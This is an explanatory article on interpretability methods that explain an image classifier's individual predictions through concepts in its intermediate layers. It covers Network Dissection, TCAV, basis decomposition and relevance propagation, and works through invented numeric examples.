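# Explaining a neural network's individual predictions by concepts in its intermediate layers

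## What it means to explain one prediction by concepts

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. It explains a neural network's output in terms of properties that the network represents in its intermediate layers, such as a mane, a wheel or the colour red. Older methods instead score each pixel or word of the input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts. By this definition, a concept need not match anything people have a word for. This makes explanation harder, because an explanation for people has to use concepts they understand, and the network may use others.

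### Layers, units and the head

A deep network computes in layers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a simple kind in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights and then replaces every negative result with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit on the input. In image networks, a unit is often a channel, which applies one small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so its activation is a map of numbers. Training sets the weights without anyone assigning a meaning to any unit.

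The activations of a layer form a vector in a space with one axis per unit. A concept may lie along one of those axes, so that a single unit represents it, or along a direction that combines many units.

The head is the part of the network after the layer under study. It is often a single linear layer, which computes a raw score, or logit, for each class as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A further function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Whether it favors one class over another depends only on the difference between their logits, which is also a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. This makes the last step of many networks easy to analyze, even when the earlier layers are complicated.

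### One prediction or the whole model

A global explanation covers everything a model does, and a local explanation covers its output on one input. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, illustrate the difference with decision trees, which are flow charts of simple tests. A small tree is its own global explanation because a reader can understand all of it. A tree with thousands of branches is too large for that, but the few tests along its path still explain any one prediction.

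Trees also illustrate built-in explanations, which are part of the model itself. Most deep networks lack these, so a separate procedure has to produce a post-hoc explanation after training. Marques-Silva uses a small tree for tic-tac-toe boards to argue that built-in explanations are not necessarily better. For one board, the path through the tree lists five conditions, but two of them, an X in the top-right corner and an X in the bottom-right, guarantee the tree's output whatever the other three squares hold. The path accurately records the computation but is more than twice as long as it needs to be. He reports that this redundancy can grow without limit as the number of features grows.

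### What a heat map leaves out

The simplest post-hoc method for a deep network uses the gradient: how fast a class's score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Gradients have a blind spot. Once a detector has saturated, a slightly thicker mane changes nothing, and the gradient at the mane is near zero even though the mane produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients as an alternative. The method starts from a neutral baseline x′, for instance a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way. For a model F, the attribution of pixel i is

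(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The attributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that a curved path from baseline to input also preserves completeness, so there are many ways to divide the same total among the pixels. Changing the baseline changes the total itself.

The attributions can be displayed over the image as a heat map. If the map highlights the area around a lion's neck, the network may have responded to the texture of the hair, its colour, the outline of the head, or dry grass visible behind it. The map would look the same in all four cases, because it shows where the influential region is but not which property of it mattered. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that such maps mark influential regions without revealing how the model represents them.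 They also note that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction. Some maps, they note, are insensitive to the model's parameters, so these maps can hardly explain what the parameters do.

The same arithmetic can attribute the score to the units or directions of an intermediate layer. This gives a list of concepts with a number for each, provided that somebody can name the concepts. People can name them by hand, but it takes less work to use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption have nearby vectors in a shared space. The similarity between the vector for "a lion's mane" and a picture's vector then gives a score for manes, without anyone having to label manes. Barez and colleagues describe a shift in this direction,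 from concepts that people must define in advance to concepts that methods draw from general-purpose models. However, a high similarity means that the phrase fits the picture according to CLIP, and does not show whether another classifier used the mane.

### Units with more than one meaning

Many units do not stand for a single concept. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) warn that explaining vision models in terms of single neurons can fail because one unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns.

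The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which a layer with n units represents many more than n features by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two units could represent three concepts if a mane produced the activations (1, 0), a wheel (0, 1) and snow (0.7, 0.7). An activation of 0.7 in the first unit could then mean a faint mane or a clear patch of snow, and only the second unit's activation distinguishes them. This works tolerably well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

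*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because units can become polysemantic even when there are no more features than units. In vision, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied four methods of picturing what activates a neuron to the same neuron and got mixed or texture-like images. It also compared, in a small pilot, 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations using a large learned dictionary. The dictionary features were substantially more interpretable according to an automated rating of generated images, but such a rating depends on the image generator as well as the unit.

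Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in one type of layer in language models give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. This is evidence against dismissing neurons altogether, though a neuron in a sparse basis can still respond to several things. An explanation can therefore give "unit 17 was active" as a reason only once someone has established what unit 17 responds to and checked that it responds to little else.

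### An invented example: lion or tiger

Suppose that problem solved. The following network is invented. One of its layers represents four concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and a linear head weighs them to choose between lion and tiger:

margin for lion = 4·mane + fur + grass − 3·stripes − 0.5

A positive margin means the prediction is lion, and a negative one means it is tiger. In one photograph the activations are mane 0.9, tawny fur 0.8, grass 0.7 and stripes 0, so the margin is 3.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 − 0 − 0.5 = 4.6, which is well above zero, and the prediction is lion.

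| Concept | Activation | Weight | Attribution | Worst value for lion | Margin lost at the worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Tawny fur | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Stripes | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |

Each concept's attribution is its weight times its activation. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same numbers, because the gradient of a weighted sum is constant. The attributions add up to 5.1, the difference between the prediction's margin of 4.6 and the baseline's margin of −0.5. By this measure, the mane accounts for most of the total and the stripes for none of it.

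Attributions divide credit for a prediction among features, but they don't identify which features are enough to guarantee it. Marques-Silva uses abductive explanations for this purpose, which *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) calls sufficient reasons. A set of features is a sufficient reason if holding those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. Marques-Silva does not cover real-valued features, but the definition also applies to them if the free features can take any value in an interval, here from 0 to 1.

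We can use the last column of the table to check whether a set of concepts is a sufficient reason. Freeing a concept lets it take its worst value, and the losses add, so the prediction holds as long as the freed concepts together lower the margin by less than 4.6. If only the mane is fixed, the other three can lower the margin by 0.8 + 0.7 + 3.0 = 4.5. This leaves 0.1, so the prediction is still lion and {mane} is a sufficient reason by itself. If the mane is freed, the margin can fall by 3.6 to 1.0. The absence of stripes must then stay fixed, since stripes could lower the margin by another 3.0. Either fur or grass can also be freed, but not both, because together they can lower the margin by 1.5. This gives the only two other minimal reasons, {fur, no stripes} with a remaining margin of 0.3 and {grass, no stripes} with 0.2.

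So one prediction has three valid reasons, and {mane} shares no features with the other two. The order in which a search tries the features can determine which reason a user sees. The standard procedure in Marques-Silva's survey starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if the prediction could otherwise change. If it tries the mane first, then fur, grass and stripes, it returns {grass, no stripes}. In the reverse order it returns {mane}. Both are minimal, but {mane} is the smallest of the three. Marques-Silva suggests that when explanation methods disagree, they may have found different valid reasons. That is fair for explanations that carry the guarantee, but not for heat maps, which don't carry it.

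Stripes have an attribution of zero, yet their absence appears in two of the three reasons. The zero results from the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an animal covered in stripes, Integrated Gradients would assign their absence an attribution of 3.0. A method that reports only the concepts active in the picture would omit stripes, even though a tiger's stripes could have changed the prediction.

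The reason {grass, no stripes} includes no part of a lion. It is still correct, and it is informative about this network because it implies that the network would classify a photograph of an empty meadow with the same grass activation as "lion", with a margin of 0.2. A sufficient reason is guaranteed to be true of the model's function, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether that function identifies lions for good reasons.

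The reasons also depend on the range of values each concept is allowed to take. If stripes can rise to 1.04 instead of 1, {mane} is no longer a reason. Units that only cut off negative values have no built-in upper limit, so whoever computes the reason has to choose one. A wide range includes combinations of values that no photograph will produce, which makes reasons longer than they need to be in practice. A narrow range gives shorter reasons, but the guarantee covers fewer combinations.

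The matching question is what could have changed the prediction to tiger. A contrastive set is a minimal set of concepts that can change the prediction when only those concepts are allowed to vary. Removing the mane alone leaves lion with a lead of 1.0, and adding stripes alone leaves a lead of 1.6, so neither is enough. Together they can lower the lead by 6.6, which makes {mane, stripes} a contrastive set. The only other one is {mane, fur, grass}, which can lower the lead by 5.1; if only two of those three vary, the prediction stays lion. Fur, grass and stripes together can lower the lead by only 4.5, which is not quite enough.

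Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets determine each other. If a change leaves some sufficient reason untouched, the prediction is still guaranteed. Every contrastive set must therefore include at least one member of every sufficient reason, and the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that do. Here they are {mane, stripes} and {mane, fur, grass}. Both contain the mane because {mane} is a sufficient reason on its own, and changing either stripes or both fur and grass breaks the other two reasons. Marques-Silva states this duality for classifiers in general, along with its converse, that the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that include at least one member of every contrastive set.

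With four concepts and a linear head, all this can be done by mental arithmetic. For a whole neural network with pixels as the features, Marques-Silva reports that computing even one minimal reason is hard in theory, and that the methods of 2022 did not scale to large models. This is a practical argument for reasoning over concepts, because the search then involves only a short list of concepts and the last part of the network.

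### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. Dasgupta and colleagues measure part of this with two probabilities. Suppose the model f gives input x a prediction f(x) along with an explanation, and a second input x′ is drawn from the data on which people will use the system.

- Consistency is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ received the same explanation as x.
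- Sufficiency is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also holds true of x′, whichever explanation x′ itself received.

In their example, a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency requires that all landscapes with the explanation "contains a zebra" get the same label. Sufficiency also requires that any picture with a zebra in it be labelled savannah, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree.

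Consistency and sufficiency can differ on real data. Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors, a method that produces short lists of conditions, to explain a model's prediction of low income for one census record. With a loose setting, 2,364 test records received the same explanation and all of them had the same prediction, so the estimated consistency was 1.0. However, the conditions held for 7,438 records, and 7,049 of these had that prediction, so sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter setting raised sufficiency to 0.98, but its conditions held for only 1,690 records.

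A sufficient reason in the logical sense scores 1 on this test for any data within its range, but only if the explanation keeps its exact values. Putting those values into words can lose the guarantee. For example, "there is grass and there are no stripes" also covers a picture with grass at 0.4, where the worst-case margin is −0.1.

The measures test whether an explanation predicts the output, so a concept that merely occurs alongside the real cause can score highly. If the invented network had a fifth concept, "savannah sky", with weight zero, and it occurred in most lion pictures and no tiger pictures, it would have perfect sufficiency on that data although it contributed nothing to any margin. Scores also depend on the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations, Anchors had the highest consistency on one and SHAP, which scores each feature's share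 in the output, had the highest on the other.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the scores. Estimating consistency requires at least two inputs with the same explanation. In a test on film reviews, one explainer highlighted every word. By definition its consistency and sufficiency are 1, because the whole review determines the prediction, but every explanation was unique, so both estimates came out at 0. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the problem isn't specific to their estimator, using two explainers on an infinite set of inputs. One gives each input its own explanation and is perfectly consistent, while the other gives shared explanations to pairs of inputs with opposite labels and scores 0.5. A finite sample will almost surely never contain both members of a pair, so testing cannot tell the two explainers apart, however large the sample.

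The number of samples the bound requires grows in proportion to the number of distinct explanations. SHAP is perfectly consistent by construction, but its estimated consistency on the census data was 0.02 because its raw scores hardly ever repeated. Rounding the scores down to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95. Short reasons drawn from a fixed list can repeat without rounding because there are few of them. With four concepts, each cited as present, cited as absent or omitted, there are at most 81 possible explanations, whereas two photographs will almost never share a heat map.

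### Two questions about a concept library

The invented network was also simpler than a real one in that its head received only the four concepts. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, and a concept library, the fixed list from which every explanation must draw, captures only part of their activity. The rest is the residual. A library describes an existing model less well when more of the computation passes through the residual, and even a small amount can invalidate a guarantee. The reason {mane} held with 0.1 to spare, so a residual that could subtract more than 0.1 from the margin would invalidate it.

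Restricting a model to the concepts in the library can make its predictions less accurate. Barez and colleagues write that models that make every prediction only from concepts people have specified often lose accuracy when those concepts do not express enough. Some later designs recover the accuracy by letting the model use extra information alongside the concepts, but then the concepts no longer account for everything the model uses.

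A concept-based explanation of a new model does not necessarily explain the original network. Someone could train a new head on mane and stripes alone and find that it separates lions from tigers as well as the original network did. Those two concepts would accurately explain the new model's predictions, but the original network might still rely on grass in the images.

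## Labelled units and directions in scene classifiers

Much of the early work on concept libraries used scene classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as kitchen, airport or ski resort. A scene consists of objects that people can name, and detecting those objects helps a network identify the scene, so it may learn to detect them even when its training data label only the scene. The networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet) date from 2012 to 2015 and are now of historical interest, but later methods build on the procedures researchers tried on them.

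### Giving each unit a name

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of units. They first merged five image collections into one, Broden, with 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes. Most of its pictures have labels for every pixel, and a pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one unit has five steps.

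1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either. This ratio is the overlap score, called intersection over union.
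5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

A unit needs only a low score to be labelled. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000 and the two overlap in 200, the score is 200/3,800, or 0.053. That is enough to label the unit a dog detector, although four fifths of the pixels it marks show something else. Low scores are partly unavoidable because the marks cover so little of the pictures. A concept that covers 5% of all pixels could score only about 0.1 even if every marked pixel fell on it.

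The activation threshold also affects which label a unit gets. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, describes two units that matched paintings and horses at the strict threshold, but both matched the colour brown at a looser one. A label such as "horse" therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, while an explanation of one picture may cite the same unit for a much weaker response.

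The researchers checked the automatic labels on an AlexNet trained on scenes. Crowd workers had described each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other workers judged whether the descriptions were valid. A further group voted on the automatic labels for the units whose descriptions passed.

| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Share of layer | Colour units | Object units | Automatic labels accepted |
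|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 36 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 45 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 44 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 19 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 12 | 114 | 71% |

In deeper layers, more units detect objects and fewer detect colours, and the automatic labels improve. Even in the fifth layer, people accepted the automatic labels for 71% of 194 units, which is only a little over half of the layer's 256. The rest either had no description that people accepted or got a label that people rejected. Some failures occur because the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, Broden has no entry for "the corner of a room", so a unit that detects corners goes unnamed. The method also cannot find a concept that several units represent jointly.

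### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues found that randomly mixing the fifth layer's units reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%. They mixed the units by applying a random rotation to the layer's activation space, which replaces each of the 256 units with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it exactly. Earlier research had suggested instead that random mixtures of units are as interpretable as the units themselves, in which case labels for single units would mean little.

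Zhou and colleagues then confirmed that a network can learn to use the mixtures. They retrained the later layers on the rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained those layers on the original activations. So two networks can be almost equally accurate but differ greatly in how many of their units people can name. The test shows that a network's own units are better candidates for concepts than random directions are, but it doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would be better still.

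A simple way to explain one prediction with labelled units is to multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted class and list the labels of the units with the largest products. Zhou and colleagues did this for a linear classifier of human actions. It recognised fishing in one picture using units for person, tree, river and water. In another, it mistook gardening for cutting vegetables, possibly because a unit labelled "table", which was on the list, had responded to the ground. They trained this classifier separately on the activations of a scene network, so the lists explain its decisions, not the scene network's own predictions.

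### Removing units

A unit can match trees without the network using it to recognise anything. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tests what units contribute by removing them from a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. A segmentation network replaced the hand-labelled pixels used in earlier work, so units could be scored against 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, including aeroplanes, which had no label in the training data.

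The researchers removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. They ranked units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on a class in the training pictures, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on new pictures. To measure accuracy on a single class, they used a balanced yes-or-no task, such as ski resort against everything else, where guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

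| Units left in the layer | Ski resort, yes or no | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important units lowered its yes-or-no accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. This changed the interpretation of earlier experiments in which deleting a unit seemed to do little. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already reported that removing one unit seriously damages accuracy on a subset of classes but barely affects overall accuracy, because averaging over all classes hides the damage.

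These results are good evidence that the units matter, but they don't show that the 20 units are a sufficient reason for a prediction. The 20 units preserve most of the accuracy when the other 492 are set to zero, but a guarantee for a particular picture would have to cover other settings too. The removals also don't test whether the units' names are accurate, since deleting the "snow" unit would do the same damage if it actually detected white slopes.

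Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for anyone to see, until the network classified it as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 pictures attacked in this way, the units that changed most were also the important ones for the original and new classes. An explanation that cited a bed would have described the network's computation accurately, even though the picture contained no bed.

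### Splitting a score into concepts

In Network Dissection, a direction is always the axis of a single unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, gave each concept its own direction. They trained a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts from Broden. Each classifier uses the activations at one position in the last convolutional layer to predict whether its concept is present there. Its weights, one per unit, give the direction in which the evidence for the concept grows. Normalised to length 1, they form the concept vector q.

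The network's linear head also has a weight vector w for each class. The method rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual r:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

It builds the sum one concept at a time, always adding the concept that makes r shortest, and allows only positive coefficients s. For a picture with activation a, the logit then splits in the same way:

w·a + b = s₁(q₁·a) + s₂(q₂·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a + b

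The split is exact and describes the original head, not a substitute classifier. Each class has its own set of concepts and coefficients, and how much each concept contributes depends on the picture.

The same equation gives the heat maps. In a network such as ResNet, a is the average of the activations over all positions in the picture, so each concept's contribution is also an average over positions. Plotting the values before averaging shows where the contribution came from. The concept maps and the residual's map add up to the single heat map of an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). For networks with several layers after the convolutional ones, Zhou and colleagues replace w with an averaged gradient, which depends on the picture, so each picture gets its own set of concepts.

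The first example is a photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden. Hedge contributed 21.0% of the score, palm 7.6%, tail 6.6%, brush 5.7%, sculpture 5.2%, sheep 4.5% and flower 3.4%. The residual accounted for the remaining 46.0%. Tail and sheep could be relevant, since gardeners do clip hedges into animals. But we can't tell from the list alone whether the network detected an animal's shape or the "sheep" vector happens to respond to dense, rounded foliage.

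The residual in this example is more than twice as large as the leading concept, and it is smaller than usual. Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% for scene classification with a 50-layer ResNet. They add that even a vast concept library might not reduce it to zero, because a network may use features that correspond to no human concept. Reporting the residual improved on explanations that omit it, and later work also measures a library's completeness, or how much of the model's accuracy the concepts can recover. But when two thirds of an explanation is unnamed, nobody can claim that the named concepts alone determine the prediction.

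Requiring positive coefficients makes explanations easier to read, but it hides concepts that count against a class. In the invented lion-or-tiger network, if each concept had its own axis, the method would put stripes in the residual. Its explanation of the lion photograph would then omit the absence of stripes, which is part of two of the three minimal reasons.

The percentages also depend on which other concepts are in the sum. The vectors for "hedge" and "palm" probably overlap, since both respond to leaves, so adding one to the sum can change the other's coefficient. This changes how the method divides credit between the concepts, even though the network is the same.

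Even so, the lists can expose suspicious decisions. VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet both recognised a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among VGG-16's main contributions. VGG-16 also recognised a market partly through "sofa". Both networks misclassified a third picture, of a recreation room with playing cards on a table. The ResNet predicted an art school, with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG-16 predicted a cafeteria, with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map".

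### What crowd workers made of the explanations

Zhou and colleagues evaluated their method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a picture, a prediction and two explanations of that prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. For each network and each pair of methods, at least 40 workers gave 200 ratings. On average, they preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition to CAM, to Grad-CAM (a gradient-based variant of CAM) and to lists of units labelled by Network Dissection. Some workers liked a single heat map for its simplicity, but most favoured the longer explanation.

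In a second experiment, both robots used the same explanation method but ran different networks that had made the same prediction. One network was always the 50-layer ResNet. When workers saw concept explanations of a single picture, they tended to judge this network more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG-16 or the smaller ResNet, and about as reasonable as a mirrored copy of itself. The differences were harder to see with CAM, while Grad-CAM showed them about as well as the concept explanations or slightly worse.

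The second result is more informative because the workers' judgements could be checked against which network was better, a fact independent of the explanations. The first experiment measured only how reasonable an explanation seemed, so an explanation can get a low rating for being faithful to a flawed network. For example, a worker who sees "sheep" next to a picture of a garden will mark the explanation down, even if the network did rely on something like a sheep.

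### From ranking concepts for a class to explaining one image

In the same year, 2018, Kim and colleagues published Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that both methods derive their concept vectors in the same way, from a linear classifier. In TCAV the users choose the concept themselves by supplying pictures with and without it, and they can do so at any layer. The method then takes all training pictures of a class and asks how many would get a higher class score if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction v:

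TCAV score = share of the class's pictures for which ∇h(a)·v > 0

Here h is the function by which the rest of the network computes the class score from the activation a. A concept counts as relevant if its score differs significantly from the scores of vectors trained on random pictures.

TCAV did well in a test with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of objects with captions written across them, so that one network relied on the caption and another on the object. Of 50 people shown pixel heat maps, 52% correctly identified what each network relied on, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With TCAV scores, people were almost always right.

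The score ranks concepts for a class and does not explain any one picture. It also uses only the sign of the gradient. If the head is linear and h is the logit, the gradient in the last layer before the head is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Even an almost irrelevant concept then scores 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences in how its vector came out in training.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found this kind of error in practice. They trained a small network to distinguish vertical from horizontal bars, which could be red or green at random. The network was right on every test picture and had no use for colour, but TCAV declared colour significant in two of its three layers. Their remedy, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, combines concept vectors with Integrated Gradients. For an activation a, a baseline a′ and a concept vector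 v of length 1, the score is

((a − a′)·v) · ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′))·v dt

The first factor measures how far the picture's activation lies from the baseline in the concept's direction. The integral is the average effect of that direction on the output along the path from the baseline to the activation. On the bars, colour scored close to zero, and orientation scored about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

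The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for pixels. Schrouff and colleagues propose using black and white images as baselines, or the picture's own activation with the concept removed, a simple form of what later work calls concept erasure. If the baseline is a − λv for some number λ, the score reduces to h(a) − h(a − λv), the drop in the output when the concept is weakened by λ.

Unlike Integrated Gradients scores on pixels, the method's scores need not add up to the change in the output. For a two-class network with a linear last layer and a neutral baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive a score of cos²θ · (p − 0.5), where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the concept vector and the last layer's weights. At p = 0.9, the output changes by 0.4, but two similar concepts, each at 30° to the weights, would score 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total. The scores are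 therefore useful for comparing concepts but do not divide up the prediction as the 2018 decomposition does.

On photographs, the local scores varied in sensible ways. "Horse" mattered more for a distant zebra and "striped" for a close one, though the researchers selected these pictures by hand. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave perfect scores to ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.91 to perceived race and 0.85 to perceived gender. Under the new scores, ball ranked first and hoop second, and the scores for perceived race and gender were indistinguishable from chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

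They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with class-level explanations, and 82% when they also saw local scores. This is a strong argument against relying on class-level rankings to explain single predictions. However, some of the gain may have a trivial source. As the short formula shows, the scores can shrink with the network's confidence, so a participant could guess "not zebra" simply because every bar was near zero. The bars were all near zero for one of the study's pictures, which showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

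### When one direction is too crude

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in the layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that training gives a network no reason to arrange concepts that way. The network has to separate the classes, and several classes can share a concept. Suppose a layer with two units places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can tell the four animals apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, so no single direction can represent stripes.

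Crabbé and van der Schaar instead represent a concept as a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. A support vector classifier with a curved boundary learns the region from 200 pictures with the concept and 200 without it. A class's score for the concept is the share of its pictures that fall inside the region. In deep layers, these classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the class scores with the share of examples that had the concept according to human annotations. The correlation was 0.86 for bird species, against 0.52 for TCAV, and 1.00 for handwritten digits, against 0.60 for TCAV. For instance, TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings.

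This comparison favours regions because a region score measures whether a class's pictures have the concept and whether the layer encodes it, which has little to do with faithfulness. The score would be just as high if the head ignored the concept. TCAV has its faults, but it does test what the output depends on. For single pictures, the region method can produce a heat map of the pixels that make the network detect a concept such as stripes, but it can't split a class score into a sum, because a region has no vector to use in the calculation.

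Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, consider regions too rigid as well, because the regions for two concepts may overlap. They fit a separate vector to each picture. Given a mask that outlines a car, for example, they find one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the activation maps matches the mask as closely as possible. The resulting vector distinguishes that car from its background. Thousands of such vectors show how a concept is distributed in the layer.

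In six networks, including vision transformers, the distributions of vectors were too complicated to describe with a single direction or region. The vectors for cars formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars, and the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. According to Mikriukov and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on as few as 50 to 100 pictures already averages out the smaller groups. The "car" vector in Interpretable Basis Decomposition may therefore fit the typical car well but fit the car in a given picture badly.

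The local vectors do not fix that decomposition. Fitting each one requires an outline of the concept in the picture, so someone must already know what to look for. The fitting also does not use the class score, so a vector can show that a layer represents a distant car differently from a near one, but not whether either contributed to the prediction "street".

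## Tracing one prediction through chosen channels: Concept Relevance Propagation

One can find out whether a concept in a layer contributed to a prediction by working backwards from the class score. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides this score among the units just before the output, divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues down to the pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted LRP to follow only the part of the score that passes through a chosen channel. The method needs no labelled pictures of concepts and no retraining, because it uses the network's own channels as its concepts.

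### Dividing the score

Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j in the next layer with weight wᵢⱼ. It adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the total zⱼ that unit j receives. If Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, meaning its share of the class score, the basic rule of LRP passes this much of it to unit i:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of unit i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds into. Since unit j distributes exactly Rⱼ to its inputs, the relevances in each layer add up to the same total, which equals the class score. This property is called conservation. It holds only approximately if units also add constants, because some relevance is then assigned to the constants.

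Here is an invented network with three pixels, whose values are 1, 2 and 1, and two channels:

mane = 2·(pixel 1) + 1·(pixel 2) = 2 + 2 = 4

grass = 0.5·(pixel 2) + 1·(pixel 3) = 1 + 1 = 2

lion score = 2·mane + 1·grass = 8 + 2 = 10

In the backward pass, mane receives 8 of the 10 points and grass receives 2. Pixels 1 and 2 each supplied half of the mane activation, so each gets 4 of the 8 points. Pixels 2 and 3 each supplied half of the grass activation, so each gets 1 point.

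| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through mane | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Through grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP heat map | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The LRP heat map is the bottom row. Pixel 2 is the brightest, but the map doesn't show that most of its relevance came through the mane channel.

A channel with zero activation adds nothing to the next layer, so it gets no relevance. LRP, like the attributions in the lion-or-tiger example, therefore assigns no relevance to the absence of stripes.

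The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives +10 and −9, its total is 1, so one input gets ten times the unit's relevance and the other gets minus nine times. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use different rules in different parts of the network. In fully connected layers they add a small number to the denominator, in most convolutional layers they count only positive contributions, and in the first layer they spread relevance evenly over all connected inputs. These rules make the maps more readable, but where only positive contributions count, a unit that lowered a channel's activation gets no relevance for doing so. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different relevances if they are written differently.

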